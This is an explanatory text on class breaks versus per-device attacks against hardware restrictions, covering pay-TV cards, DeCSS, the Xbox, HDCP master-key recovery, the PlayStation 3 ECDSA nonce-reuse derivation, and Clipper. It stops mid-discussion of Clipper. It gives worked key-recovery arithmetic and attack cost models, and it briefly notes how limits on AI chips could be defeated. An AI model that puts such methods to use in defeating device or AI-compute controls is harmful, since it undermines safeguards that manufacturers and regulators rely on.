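# Class Breaks and Per-Device Attacks on Hardware Restrictions

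## What separates a class break from a per-device attack?

A hardware restriction is a limit that a manufacturer builds into a device to control what its owner can do with it. Game consoles run only licensed games, television decoders open only the channels a household has paid for, and many phones connect to only one company's network. Owners often want to remove these limits, and unlike burglars, they can work on the device at home for months with whatever tools they can afford. When one owner succeeds, the damage to the manufacturer depends mostly on whether that success helps anyone else.

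*Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, compares the smartcards issued by pay-television companies and banks. Both kinds carry a small computer on a chip that stores secret keys and calculates with them, but the damage from extracting a key can differ greatly. Broadcasters often put the same key into every subscriber's card, so a pirate who extracted it once could make and sell hundreds of thousands of counterfeits. A thief who extracts the key from a bank card can steal only from that card's account, and must repeat the work on another card to reach a second account. Banks could therefore accept moderately protected chips, while pay-TV companies, which had far more to lose from one break, led innovation in chip defences.

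An attack like the one on the television cards is a class break, because once someone has found it, it defeats the restriction on every unit of a type with little further effort or expense per unit. An attack like the one on the bank card is a per-device attack, because the attacker must repeat most of the effort and expense on each unit.

### Keys and code in a locked device

Most restrictions in modern devices depend on software that the owner cannot replace. Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip or device, and its maker can usually update it. The boot ROM is the first code a chip runs at power-on. The factory fixes it in the silicon, and usually not even the maker can change it afterwards.

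In secure boot, the boot ROM runs the next piece of firmware only if it carries a valid digital signature from the maker. That firmware checks the piece after it in the same way, and so on up to the operating system or the game. The restriction is usually a few lines of this signed code. To remove it, an owner has to get the device to run altered code, which has no valid signature.

The signatures depend on a pair of matching numbers. The maker keeps one, the signing key, and uses it to produce signatures. Every device holds the other, which can check signatures but not produce them, so an owner gains nothing by extracting it.

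A shared key is a secret that is the same in every unit, or one that every unit trusts. The pay-TV key is the first kind. A maker's signing key is the second, because every device will accept any code signed with it, although no device contains the key itself. A device key differs from unit to unit. Recent iPhones have one, which the factory burns into the main chip as a pattern of tiny fuses. Anderson described how a laboratory can strip such a chip one layer at a time, stain it and read the fuses directly. This destroys the chip, so he thought it of limited interest where every device has a different key. If all the phones had the same key, an attacker would need to destroy only one to learn it.

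ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes the rules that laboratories use to score attacks on smartcards. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) also grades secrets by how hard it would be for an outsider to get them from the manufacturer. Keys that sign firmware updates are an example of a "critical" secret, which only a few people or machines inside the company may share. Keys that a chip generates inside itself are graded higher. The manufacturer has no way of knowing these keys, so it can't leak them as it could leak a signing key.

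Device keys protect only what depends on them. If the boot ROM has a programming error, every unit has it, whatever keys the factory installed.

### Schneier's definition, and where it needs tightening

The security writer Bruce Schneier largely popularized the term "class break". *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) defines it as a vulnerability that breaks "not just one system, but an entire class of systems". His main example was the door lock. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with another of the same design. With the electronic locks on hotel rooms, an attacker may find a flaw that lets a single key card open every door, then publish software that lets unskilled people do the same. Schneier compared the change to the difference between burglaries, which affect a few houses in a neighbourhood each year, and floods, which affect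 all of them or none. He added that attackers, unlike floods, study the defences and look for class breaks on purpose.

The idea is older than the essay. Schneier had used the term in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003), and engineers were already arguing in 2002 about "break once, run everywhere" (BORE) attacks. Nomen Nescio (2002), a pseudonymous contributor to a cryptography mailing list, spelled out the abbreviation in a dispute over Palladium, a Microsoft security design. Wagner (2002) replied that whether a design resists such attacks depends on the application that runs on it. "Break once, run everywhere" is in some ways the better phrase because it distinguishes breaking a system from running the resulting attack.

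Slade (2004), in a review of *Beyond Fear*, complained that "class break" overlaps with established ideas such as the single point of failure, a component whose failure brings down a whole system. The complaint is fair for shared keys, since a signing key is a single point of failure for every device that trusts it. It fits less well where devices share only a flaw. Two consoles in different houses do not depend on each other or on any common part, and the same attack works on both only because they are copies.

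A class break differs from a per-device attack in how much work remains at the second unit. Two reader comments on the blog copy of Schneier's *Class Breaks* illustrate this. A commenter signing as PJ pointed out that practically every padlock fails if someone chills it with liquid nitrogen and hits it with a hammer. All padlocks share this weakness, but the attacker still has to visit them one by one, so a shared flaw is not enough to make a class break. Another commenter described the mechanical locks with a master key that many buildings use. A person who holds an ordinary key to one door can work out the master by cutting test keys, one pin at a time, and then open every door in the building. Mechanical locks can therefore suffer class breaks as well as electronic ones. Because the distinction depends on the work left for the attacker, the term is more useful for describing attacks than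 vulnerabilities.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

The tools for finding an attack can be entirely different from the tools for repeating it. An attack that took a team of specialists and an electron microscope to discover may therefore still spread, so it is unsafe to classify attacks by the equipment their discoverers used, as people tend to do.

Smartcard copying is an example. By Anderson's figures, reverse-engineering firms in China charge about 30 cents for each logic gate they reconstruct, and a typical smartcard has about 100,000 gates, so a customer can buy a working simulation of the chip for about $30,000. The customer pays this once per type of card, and after that, cloning another card of the same type costs as much as extracting its memory. In 2016, researchers demonstrated a way to read the stored bits with a scanning electron microscope, with perhaps half a dozen errors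 in 256K of memory.

If the memory contains a shared key, one session at the microscope gives the pirate what is needed for every clone, whereas if it contains a device key, each card takes its own session. The laboratory, staff and technique are the same in both cases, so the arrangement of the keys alone decides whether the result is a class break.

The smartcard industry has scored the two stages separately for years. Under ENISA's rules, "identification" covers devising an attack and demonstrating it on the product, and "exploitation" covers repeating it on another copy. Each stage is scored in points, and more points mean a harder attack. The rules assume that a different attacker carries out the exploitation, using a script written by the discoverer. The script gives details such as the exact spot and moment at which to disturb the chip, so the second attacker need not search for them.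 If identification has exposed a master key common to all units, exploitation generally scores zero, because the key is part of the script.

In a conference talk, Thiebeauld (2015) rated a statistical attack that recovers an encryption key from a secure chip. Finding the attack takes an expert up to a month and requires closely guarded information about the design. Repeating it takes a proficient operator less than a day, using public information. Both stages need specialised equipment. The scores Thiebeauld listed add up to 17 for finding the attack and 9 for repeating it, for a total of 26. If the chip had held a master key, the 9 points for repeating the attack would not count, and the total would be 17.

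According to a footnote in the rules, ENISA's assumption that the script reaches everybody is pessimistic, because criminal groups that compete for profit have reason not to share. A secret class break benefits only the group that has it, and other groups must discover it themselves. Once an attack is published, anyone can download it and skip that work.

### The cost model

Two quantities capture most of this. The fixed cost F is what it costs to find and develop an attack, and somebody pays it once. The unit cost u is what it costs to apply the known attack to one more device. The total cost of unlocking N devices is then

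C(N) = F + N·u

An attack has a fixed development cost, F, and a cost u for each of the N devices it is applied to. In a class break, nearly all the money goes into F because u is close to zero. In a per-device attack, the total cost of applying the attack, N·u, soon exceeds F as the number of devices grows.

Research on the economics of online crime uses a similar model. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, called an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost, or C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), and non-scalable if the cost rises in proportion to N. An earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), made the same distinction in terms of effort, with scalable attacks taking almost the same effort however many users they hit and non-scalable attacks needing work on each user. Under the formula above, an attack is scalable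 by Herley's definition as long as N·u is small relative to F. The turning point is N = F/u, where the attacker has spent as much on applying the attack as on finding it. If F = $200,000, that point is 400 units when u = $500 and 200,000 units when u = $1.

Herley concluded that most attacks don't scale, and that physical attacks in particular don't, because getting close to a million users costs far more than getting close to one. This argument only partly applies to hardware restrictions. Herley's criminals must find and approach each victim, but when a restriction binds the owner, the attacker already has the devices. For a firm with 10,000 locked units in a warehouse, the only cost per unit is the bench work.

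Bench work sometimes goes wrong, and a slip with a drill or a soldering iron can kill the device. Suppose that each attempt costs m in labour and materials and ends either with an unlocked device or, with probability q, with a ruined one worth V. The average attempt then costs m + qV. Only a fraction 1 − q of attempts succeed, so the attacker needs 1/(1 − q) of them on average for each success, which gives

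u = (m + qV)/(1 − q)

If m is $40 and q is one in ten (both figures are invented), u is $90/0.9, or $100, for a $500 console. For a $5,000 machine, u is $600, of which labour is a small part. A high device price therefore gives some protection against clumsy attacks. That protection weakens as operators improve. For example, if practice cuts the failure rate to one in twenty, the $600 falls to about $305. Most of the ruined units will probably come early, while the attacker is still learning, and it makes sense to count those in F.

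Money is not the only limit. A bench attack also takes time:

days needed = N / (number of benches × units per bench per day)

An attacker who adds benches must also staff them, and skilled operators may be harder to find than equipment. Software almost entirely avoids this limit because owners can all run it on their own devices at the same time.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented to illustrate the model. Attack A is a software exploit that costs $2,000,000 to develop and $1 per device to install. Attack B is a bench procedure that costs $200,000 to develop and $500 per device, including spoiled units. The attacker using B runs five benches, each finishing eight devices a day.

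| Devices unlocked | Total cost of A | Total cost of B | Bench time for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000,100 | $250,000 | 2.5 days |
| 1,000 | $2,001,000 | $700,000 | 25 days |
| 3,600 | $2,003,600 | $2,000,000 | 90 days |
| 10,000 | $2,010,000 | $5,200,000 | 250 days |
| 100,000 | $2,100,000 | $50,200,000 | 2,500 days |

The two attacks cost the same at about 3,600 devices, where B's extra $499 per device adds up to A's extra $1,800,000 of development. Somebody with a few hundred devices would choose the bench, and somebody with 10,000 would pay for the exploit if one were available. The size of the target population therefore affects which attack people look for. This also matters for proposals to restrict AI chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), for example, aims to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

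Whether either attack is worth making depends on G, the gain from each unlocked device. Unlocking one more unit is worthwhile if G exceeds u, and the attack is profitable overall if N·(G − u) exceeds F. If G is $300, attack B loses money on every device, while attack A breaks even at about 6,700 devices. If G is $1,000, B breaks even at 400 devices and A at about 2,000. A well-known per-device attack may therefore almost never be used on a cheap product, even if the same attack could support a business when the product is valuable.

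*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) uses a simpler version of this calculation for software crime, in which an attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and developing the exploit. The formula has no unit cost, so in effect it describes a pure class break. It helps explain why criminals rarely target programs with only a handful of users, since the profit from so few victims is unlikely to cover the fixed cost. Rare hardware gets the same accidental protection, which weakens when anything lowers F, including better tools for finding flaws.

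The model leaves out the maker's response. Herley observed that scalable attacks alert defenders because an attack that reaches millions of people gets noticed. If the flaw is in firmware, the maker can issue an update, and attackers have to spend something like F again to break the new version. If it is in the boot ROM, the maker cannot remove it from units already sold. A per-device attack in a private workshop attracts less attention, so it may keep working longer.

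### Between the two ends

Few real attacks have a unit cost u of exactly zero, and most per-device attacks reuse some work from earlier devices. Class breaks and per-device attacks are therefore two ends of a range, and the requirements that raise u move an attack toward the per-device end. ENISA's points for smartcards give a rough idea of how much each requirement matters relative to the others, but they measure difficulty on an agreed scale and do not convert into money.

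| Requirement | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |
| No particular skill | 0 | 0 |
| A proficient operator | 2 | 2 |
| An expert | 5 | 4 |
| Standard tools (up to €10,000) | 1 | 2 |
| Specialised tools (€10,000 to €200,000) | 3 | 4 |
| Bespoke tools (over €200,000) | 5 | 6 |

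A tool's price matters less if an attacker can reuse it. An attacker who buys a €150,000 laser station and opens 10,000 devices with it spends €15 per device on the station, so most of the purchase behaves like a fixed cost. Renting reduces the upfront cost further. Anderson put the price of a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and rewires chips at nanometre scale, at about a hundred dollars an hour, and ENISA's rules allow laboratories to reconsider the "bespoke" label for equipment that attackers can rent. The attacker still has to pay for the machine time each device takes.

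Skill is harder to spread over many units. Almost anyone can carry out an attack if the script is good enough for a beginner, but some procedures need an expert even when they are fully written down. ENISA's rules give the ion beam as an example. *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features in Integrated Circuits for Smart Cards* (2021) states that attackers can automate hardware attacks far less often than software attacks, and that hardware attacks often require expert knowledge of the specific chip and a large supply of identical samples. This describes finding an attack well, but it applies less to repeating one, because once a laboratory has recovered a shared key, a computer can copy it.

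Time earns more points at the repeating stage, where a task of a few days scores double. How long an attack can usefully take also depends on how long the secret stays useful. ENISA's rules contrast two cards. One works with an online system and holds only its own keys, which the operator cancels within days of a reported loss, so an attack that needs a week to extract them is useless. The other holds keys for the entire system. Operators replace a generation of cards only about every three to five years, so even a class break that takes a year can be worthwhile.

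Damage affects q and V, as above, and also matters because the supply of devices is limited. If the attack destroys one unit in five, an attacker who wants 8,000 working units has to start with 10,000, and may be unable to buy the extra 2,000 at any price. ENISA's rules account for limited supply by treating an attack on a product with a run of 20,000 copies as impractical if repeating it would take 248 samples or more.

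An attack's cost per device also depends on whether it survives a restart. Some attacks change a device permanently, for example by installing altered firmware. Others change only what is in working memory, so the restriction returns when the device restarts and the boot ROM runs its checks again. The unit cost of these attacks includes every restart in the device's remaining life. At a hypothetical $2 of labour per restart, a machine that restarts weekly costs its owner $312 over three years, while one that runs for months at a time costs very little. Owners can sometimes avoid this recurring expense with a modchip, a small add-on board inside the device that repeats the attack at each start. But somebody still has to open every unit to install the board, so the attack remains well short of a class break.

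A restriction can also depend on more than one device, in which case an attacker may need to compromise fewer devices than they want to unlock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that some proposed limits on AI chips would fail if an attacker compromised a few devices at high cost, whereas defeating others would require compromising every device. In the first case, even a per-device attack with a high u can be cheap overall, because the attacker pays u only a few times.

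## How does one recovered key unlock every unit?

A shared key is the most direct route to a class break because the key is just a number, which is easy to copy once recovered. Attackers have recovered shared keys for pay-television cards, DVDs, two games consoles and a video cable standard, though the work required varied enormously.

### Pay-television cards

A satellite broadcaster sends one scrambled signal across a whole continent, and a smartcard in each subscriber's decoder controls which channels the household can watch. *Copyright and DRM*, another chapter of Anderson's *Security Engineering*, describes the usual design of the 1990s. The broadcast carried a stream of control messages alongside the picture. The card combined them with a master key K to produce a short-lived key, the control word, which the decoder used to unscramble the picture:

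CW = MAC(K; control messages)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can compute without the key K. The card produced a new control word about every half-second. If a subscriber stopped paying, the operator broadcast an order for that card to stop producing them. Because K was the same in every card, pirates could make copies that kept working despite these orders.

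Demand for pirate cards grew after 1993, when "Star Trek", which viewers across Europe had been receiving from British satellites, was encrypted. In Germany nobody could buy it legally at any price, and Ireland and Canada had no law against selling forged cards. The chips were also easy to attack. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note*, reported buying everything they needed to expose a working smartcard chip for $30 in a pharmacy. A pirate could then rest fine needles on the chip's bus, the internal wiring between processor and memory, and record what passed through it. This was very easy with cards that followed a recommended industry practice of checking their whole memory for errors at every start, because the check sent all of the code and data across the bus.

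*Tamper Resistance* describes the operators' first defence, which was to load each card with several keys or algorithms and use only the current ones, so that the spares never appeared on the bus. When pirate cards came on the market, the operator broadcast a command that switched genuine cards to a spare. The pirates' customers lost their picture until the pirates had probed a genuine card again and sent out new cards or updates. Each extraction still served every customer, but the operator could force the pirates to repeat it. Oliver Kömmerling defeated this defence with an attack that damages the part of the chip that interprets instructions, so that the processor steps through its memory from beginning to end and reveals the spare keys along with the active one.

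Once the spares were gone, the operator had to replace the cards, which cost several dollars per subscriber when most subscriptions brought in less than $20 a month. Operators did not want to do this more than once a year, but pirates were selling clones of each new card within months. By the middle of 1995 Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster, was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards. Chris Cary, a British pirate, paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer Sky's card. To make that work useless, a broadcaster with five million subscribers would have to spend $25 million on new cards, assuming $5 each.

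Because of this imbalance, operators turned to cheaper remedies. One was to broadcast small programs for the cards to run. If a pirate card differed from a genuine one in any detail, even in its timing, the program could use the difference to make the pirate card compute wrong control words.

Another system, Eurocrypt, gave each card its own subscriber key and arranged the cards as the leaves of a binary tree, with a group key at every branching point. Each card held the group keys on its path up to the master key. If one subscriber key turned up in pirate cards, the operator could send everybody else a new master key by encrypting it under group keys that the compromised card lacked. A tree with ten million leaves has about 24 levels and needs roughly two messages per level, so the operator could replace the master key with fewer than fifty messages. But the operator first had to find out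 which key had leaked, and a pirate card containing several subscriber keys made that harder.

It was also possible to get a master key without probing. Somebody bought a second-hand PC, looked through its hard disk and undeleted one operator's entire subscriber management system, including the master keys. Enthusiasts then wrote software that imitated a subscriber card completely. Protection on the chip could not have prevented this, because the operator needs a copy of any key it shares with its cards.

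### DVDs and DeCSS

Unlike pay-TV operators, who could send messages to their cards, the makers of the DVD, introduced in 1996, had no way to send messages to players in people's homes. The film studios refused to release their best films without copy protection, so the industry hurriedly added the Content Scramble System (CSS). Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2003) explained its basic weakness in *Self-Protecting Digital Content*. A player has to work without a network connection, so the factory loads it with every key it will ever need.

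The keys in CSS differed between manufacturers but not between players from the same manufacturer. If one manufacturer's key leaked, the studios were supposed to press new discs that players with that key could not decode. Kocher and colleagues doubted that this would have worked even with good cryptography, because customers would not have accepted a major brand's players being unable to play new films. A group key limits a break to one group only if the maker is willing to cut that group off.

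The cryptography in CSS was so weak that revocation made no difference. American export rules limited CSS to 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. *Copyright and DRM* puts the effective length at only 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities, a search almost 17 million times smaller. In 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, reverse-engineered the algorithm and wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. Anyone who downloaded it could then decrypt other discs without repeating his work.

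Industry lawyers won injunctions against people who posted DeCSS, but the injunctions only spread it further. It appeared on foreign websites, on T-shirts and in songs. A leaked key for AACS, the protection system on Blu-ray discs, later spread the same way. Norway prosecuted Johansen, and a court acquitted him on appeal in 2003. Kocher and colleagues concluded that nobody could repair CSS without making every existing player obsolete. The DVD business still survived. Anderson notes that by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales. Copying a film still took some effort, and most customers went on buying discs.

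### One Xbox's internal bus

Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, used secure boot, so owners could not simply replace its software. The start-up code in its flash memory was encrypted, and the key was in a small hidden boot ROM. The ROM was in the southbridge, a support chip separate from the main processor, so the processor had to fetch the ROM's contents over a bus each time the console started.

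In 2002 Andrew Huang, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attached a purpose-built probe to that bus on one console, recorded the traffic at start-up and found the key in it. The work took specialist skill and physical access, and its equipment was typical of a per-device attack. But the Xbox had no keys unique to each console (bushing, marcan and colleagues, *Console Hacking 2010*, 2010), so Huang's key worked on every console of the same design and nobody else needed to repeat the measurement.

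The key made it possible to write start-up code that an Xbox would accept, but an owner still had to get the code into the console. At first this usually meant opening the case and fitting a modchip. In the cost model, Huang's work reduced the cryptographic part of u to zero but left the cost of parts and soldering. The same split between cryptographic and physical costs appears whenever a restriction depends on a shared key and the software that enforces it sits inside a closed box.

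Console makers learned from the Xbox. According to the transcript of *Console Hacking 2010*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual German hacker conference, every later console had its boot ROM inside the main processor, where a probe on the circuit board cannot easily reach it. The next three consoles on the speakers' list, the Xbox 360, the PlayStation 3 and the Nintendo Wii, also had different keys in each unit.

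### HDCP, where forty devices were enough

Giving every unit its own key can fail to prevent attacks like those on the pay-TV cards and the Xbox, as it did with HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection). HDCP encrypts video on the cable between, for example, a disc player and a television, and checks that both devices come from licensed manufacturers. Each device has its own private key, but a licensing authority calculates all of these keys from one master secret, using a method that allowed attackers to work backwards from the device keys to the secret.

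A device's public key is a row of forty binary digits, twenty of them 1s. Its private key is a list of forty large numbers. When two devices connect, they exchange public keys, and each adds up the numbers in its own private key at the positions where the other's public key has a 1. Both get the same total, which becomes their shared secret. The totals match because the authority made each private key by adding up rows of a single secret 40-by-40 table of numbers, using the device's public key to select the rows.

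A miniature version with a table of two rows shows the problem. Suppose that the secret rows are (3, 5) and (5, 2).

- Device A has the public key (1, 0), which selects the first row, so its private key is (3, 5).
- Device B has the public key (1, 1), which selects both rows, so its private key is their sum, (8, 7).
- A uses B's public key to add 3 and 5 and gets 8. B uses A's public key to pick out its first number, which is also 8.

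An attacker who extracts only A's key has the first row but not the 2 in the corner of the table. With both keys, the attacker can subtract one from the other to get (5, 2), which completes the table, and can then calculate any device's private key without touching the device.

Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues (2001), in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, showed that the full-sized system has the same weakness. Forty private keys are enough if the matching public keys are sufficiently independent of one another, and a desktop computer then recovers the master secret in seconds. To see how often a random collection of devices would do, they generated 10,000 sets of each size:

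| Devices opened | Chance that they reveal the master secret |
|---|---|
| 40 | 29.5% |
| 42 | 77.3% |
| 44 | 94.0% |
| 46 | 98.2% |
| 48 | 99.7% |
| 50 | 99.9% |

The attacker can check that a set of forty devices will work before opening any of them, because each device gives its public key to anything that connects to it.

The result is a threshold. Suppose that extracting one device's private key costs x. An attacker who wants the private keys of N devices pays

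C(N) ≈ N·x, for N below about 40

C(N) ≈ 40·x, for any larger N

Up to the threshold of forty keys, this is a per-device attack, with labour and risk on each unit. With fewer than forty, the attacker can calculate other private keys only for devices whose public keys happen to be combinations of those already collected. Beyond the threshold, the attacker can calculate millions more at no extra cost. If x were $1,000 (an invented figure), breaking a standard used in millions of products would cost $40,000. The cost of the forty extractions belongs in F.

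Crosby and colleagues thought that the forty keys needed to recover HDCP's master secret could cost very little. An attacker could extract them from forty different video programs or pieces of hardware, or could become a licensee, since the licence agreement offered 10,000 key pairs for $16,000. At $1.60 a pair, forty come to $64. HDCP devices checked a revocation list before accepting a partner, but a person with the master secret could generate new keys that were not on it. Crosby and colleagues also described a receiver that presents each partner's public key as its own, which no blacklist could stop.

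The publication had little immediate effect. About five years later, *HDCP Could Have Been Better*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, found that Hollywood's plans still relied on HDCP. The mathematics was public, but nobody had yet published the master secret.

### How the HDCP master key came out

In September 2010, an anonymous post on the website Pastebin gave a forty-by-forty table of numbers, with instructions for generating keys from it. Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed within days that the table was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. Intel wondered whether somebody had leaked the table or cracked it. In *The Master Key*, segher and Wanda (2024) report that they and their colleagues had calculated it using the method that Crosby and colleagues described.

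The group got its first keys for free when one member found a key pair in a device's firmware update. That member then found several more, for a total of between seven and nine. The group considered buying Mac laptops for the rest but could not easily extract the keys. Meanwhile, Wanda had been studying the security processor in certain Nvidia graphics chips for a project to write an open-source driver. Cards with these chips stored their HDCP keys encrypted, and the same key decrypted them in every card. The chips also had a fuse key that differed from unit to unit, but Nvidia had not used it to protect the HDCP keys. A flaw in the security processor exposed the common key, and the group could then read the HDCP key from any card of that generation.

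That made the recovery two class breaks, one inside the other. Breaking one Nvidia secret turned device key extraction from a laboratory project into a routine procedure, and repeating that procedure a few dozen times broke the HDCP standard for every manufacturer. A colleague known as bushing bought about 45 graphics cards from an online shop. The group read the cards and returned them, and made a small profit because the shop refunded the current price, which had risen.

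The group also took care not to identify the devices they had used. The equations do not determine every number in the table, so segher filled in the rest with random values, in case anybody could use those numbers to work out which keys had gone into the calculation.

Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explained that the leaked master key defeated both of HDCP's protections. Anyone who observed two devices connecting could calculate their private keys and decrypt the video, and anyone could make an unlicensed device that passed the check. It predicted little change for consumers because mainstream manufacturers would keep buying licences. A news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* gave another reason to expect a slow effect. Using the HDCP key required custom hardware, whereas DeCSS ran on any PC, so the threat was black-market equipment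 rather than a free download. Huang, writing as bunnie, later built custom hardware for *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links*. His device sat between a video source and a screen, calculated both private keys from the public ones and replaced individual pixels in the encrypted picture as it passed. HDCP version 2, examined in Cryptography Engineering's *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012), replaced the home-made key scheme with standard encryption.

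### The PlayStation 3 and a number that repeated

Two members of the same group, bushing and segher, were among the speakers who broke the PlayStation 3 a few months later. Sony had designed the console with keys unique to each unit, encrypted storage and secure boot, and had kept the private key for signing its code inside the company. In December 2010, the hacker group fail0verflow announced at the Chaos Communication Congress that it had calculated that key from Sony's signatures.

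Sony signed code with ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. ECDSA calculates "modulo n", meaning that it keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by a fixed number n. To divide by a number, it multiplies by that number's inverse. The product of a number and its inverse leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. The signer signs a piece of code as follows.

1. Reduce the code to a number z, its hash. Anybody can do this.
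2. Pick a secret random number k, and never use it again.
3. Calculate r from k. Anybody who had k could repeat the calculation, but working back from r to k is not feasible.
4. Calculate s = (z + r·d)/k modulo n, where d is the private key.

The signature is the pair (r, s). An outsider who sees one signature has one equation and two unknowns, k and d. Each further signature adds an equation but also a new k, so there is always one more unknown than there are equations. This protection fails if the signer uses the same k twice. Because r depends only on k, both signatures then contain the same r, which makes the repetition easy to notice.

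Suppose that Sony signs two programs, with hashes z1 and z2, using the same k. Multiplying each equation for s by k gives

s1·k = z1 + r·d

s2·k = z2 + r·d

The term r·d is the same in both lines and disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

(s1 − s2)·k = z1 − z2

k = (z1 − z2)/(s1 − s2) modulo n

Putting k back into the first line gives the private key:

d = (s1·k − z1)/r modulo n

The derivation can be checked by hand with small numbers, such as n = 23, d = 7, k = 5, z1 = 10 and z2 = 4. A real system computes r from k by arithmetic on an elliptic curve, but this example uses r = 3, since the derivation works for any r that has an inverse modulo 23. The inverse of 5 is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70, which is 1 more than 3 × 23.

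- Signing the first program: z1 + r·d = 10 + 21 = 31, which leaves 8. Then 8 × 14 = 112, which leaves 20, so s1 = 20.
- Signing the second: z2 + r·d = 4 + 21 = 25, which leaves 2. Then 2 × 14 = 28, which leaves 5, so s2 = 5.

The attacker sees r = 3, both values of s and both hashes, and calculates:

- k = (10 − 4)/(20 − 5) = 6/15. The inverse of 15 is 20, because 15 × 20 = 300, which is 1 more than 13 × 23. So k = 6 × 20 = 120, which leaves 5.
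- d = (20 × 5 − 10)/3 = 90/3 = 30, which leaves 7.

The attacker recovers both secrets exactly, without guessing. The real n has dozens of digits, but the arithmetic is no harder for a computer. A reader of *PlayStation 3 code signing cracked* (2010), on the Linux news site LWN, summarised the talk in the same terms, saying that two signatures made with the same random number reveal the private key. In the programme for 38C3's *The master key* (2024), segher called Sony's error a "brain fart".

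Within days, George Hotz published the console's root key. SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reported that anyone could use it to sign code that a PlayStation 3 would accept as Sony's. The keys unique to each console made no difference, because every console trusted the same signing key. The final calculation required no physical probing and had to be done only once. Sony could immediately start choosing k properly, but that could not fix the signatures it had already distributed.

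### Secrets in the device and secrets at the maker

The pay-TV card and the DVD player both contained the secret that the attacker wanted, and better chips could only have made it harder to extract. A PlayStation 3 needed only Sony's public key to check a signature, so Sony could keep the private signing key in one place, where it was much easier to guard than in millions of consoles. Anderson and Kuhn wrote in 1996 that public-key methods could reduce the number of universal secrets to a few certification keys, which their owner could then protect in depth.

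This arrangement suits a device that has to refuse unauthorised code, because checking the code requires no secret. But a decoder or disc player has to decrypt something, so it must contain a secret key, and the designer can only choose how many units share it. Attestation has the same problem, because a chip that signs statements about itself must hold a signing key.

Even where devices need only a public key, the maker's private key remains a single point of failure. An outsider can obtain it through theft, a dishonest employee or a mistake in the signing software. Sony's key was exposed by such a mistake, which no protection inside the console could have prevented. Replacing the key is also difficult, because if the matching public key is in the boot ROM, devices already sold will accept signatures made with the stolen private key for as long as they work. The same would be true of a key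 that a regulator used to authorise the use of AI chips.

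## How does one flaw in a shared design unlock every unit?

A class break can happen even if the manufacturer keeps every key secret. All units of a product run the same code and follow the same protocol (the agreed steps by which devices exchange messages), so a flaw in either is present in every unit. An attacker can start looking for one without inside help by examining any unit bought from a shop.

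Strong physical protection does not help against such mistakes. *Tamper Resistance* describes the IBM 4758, a security processor that banks used in the early 2000s to protect customers' PINs. A membrane inside it detected cutting and drilling, and Anderson's group never found a way to attack the hardware. But Anderson and Mike Bond found that a programmer with access to the host computer could send the processor a series of permitted commands that together revealed PINs or keys. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune attacked another maker's security module. They searched for flaws in an emulator, a software imitation of the module that came with its development kit, so the search put no hardware at risk. They found a programming error, confirmed it on a real module, and wrote code that installed altered firmware and read out all the secrets.

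### Code that can change and code that cannot

A maker can correct firmware on units already sold, but not a boot ROM. According to TU Graz's lecture slides *iOS Platform Security* (2026), Apple can update everything on an iPhone that runs after the boot ROM. If someone finds an error in the operating system, Apple can sign and send out a corrected version.

Apple's *Glossary* describes the boot ROM as code that neither Apple nor an attacker can alter. This is intentional because secure boot has to start from code that nobody can tamper with, and attackers would target any method Apple had of rewriting it. But Apple also cannot correct mistakes in that code. iMore's *Checkm8, the iPhone 4s to iPhone X bootrom exploit, explained* noted that nearly every update to Apple's operating system closes some flaws, whereas every device with a broken boot ROM had so far stayed broken.

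Even a flaw in updatable code goes away only if the owner installs the update. Owners usually want a fix for a flaw that exposes them to thieves, but they may decline one for a flaw that removes a restriction they dislike. An owner who has already updated may be able to reinstall the old version, which still has a valid signature, unless the device records version numbers and rejects earlier ones. Makers can pressure owners to update by requiring the latest version for online services or new games, but this has no effect on owners who use neither.

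### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed a chip that would encrypt telephone calls and data while leaving investigators a way to listen. Users were not supposed to be able to use the encryption without giving the government access, but *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that they could.

Two Clipper devices began each conversation by agreeing on a session key, a temporary secret used only for that conversation. The sending chip then transmitted a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, of 128 bits:

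- 32 bits gave the chip's serial number.
- 80 bits held the session key, encrypted with a device key of which two government agencies each kept half.
- 16 bits held a checksum, a short number that the chip calculated from the rest of the field and from details of the session.

The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that every chip shared. An investigator with a wiretap could read the serial number with the family key, obtain the two halves of the device key from the agencies, and recover the session key.

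To stop users from leaving out the field, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid one. But the receiver did not have the sender's device key, so it could check only the checksum and could not verify that the field contained the session key. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string had one chance in 65,536 of passing.

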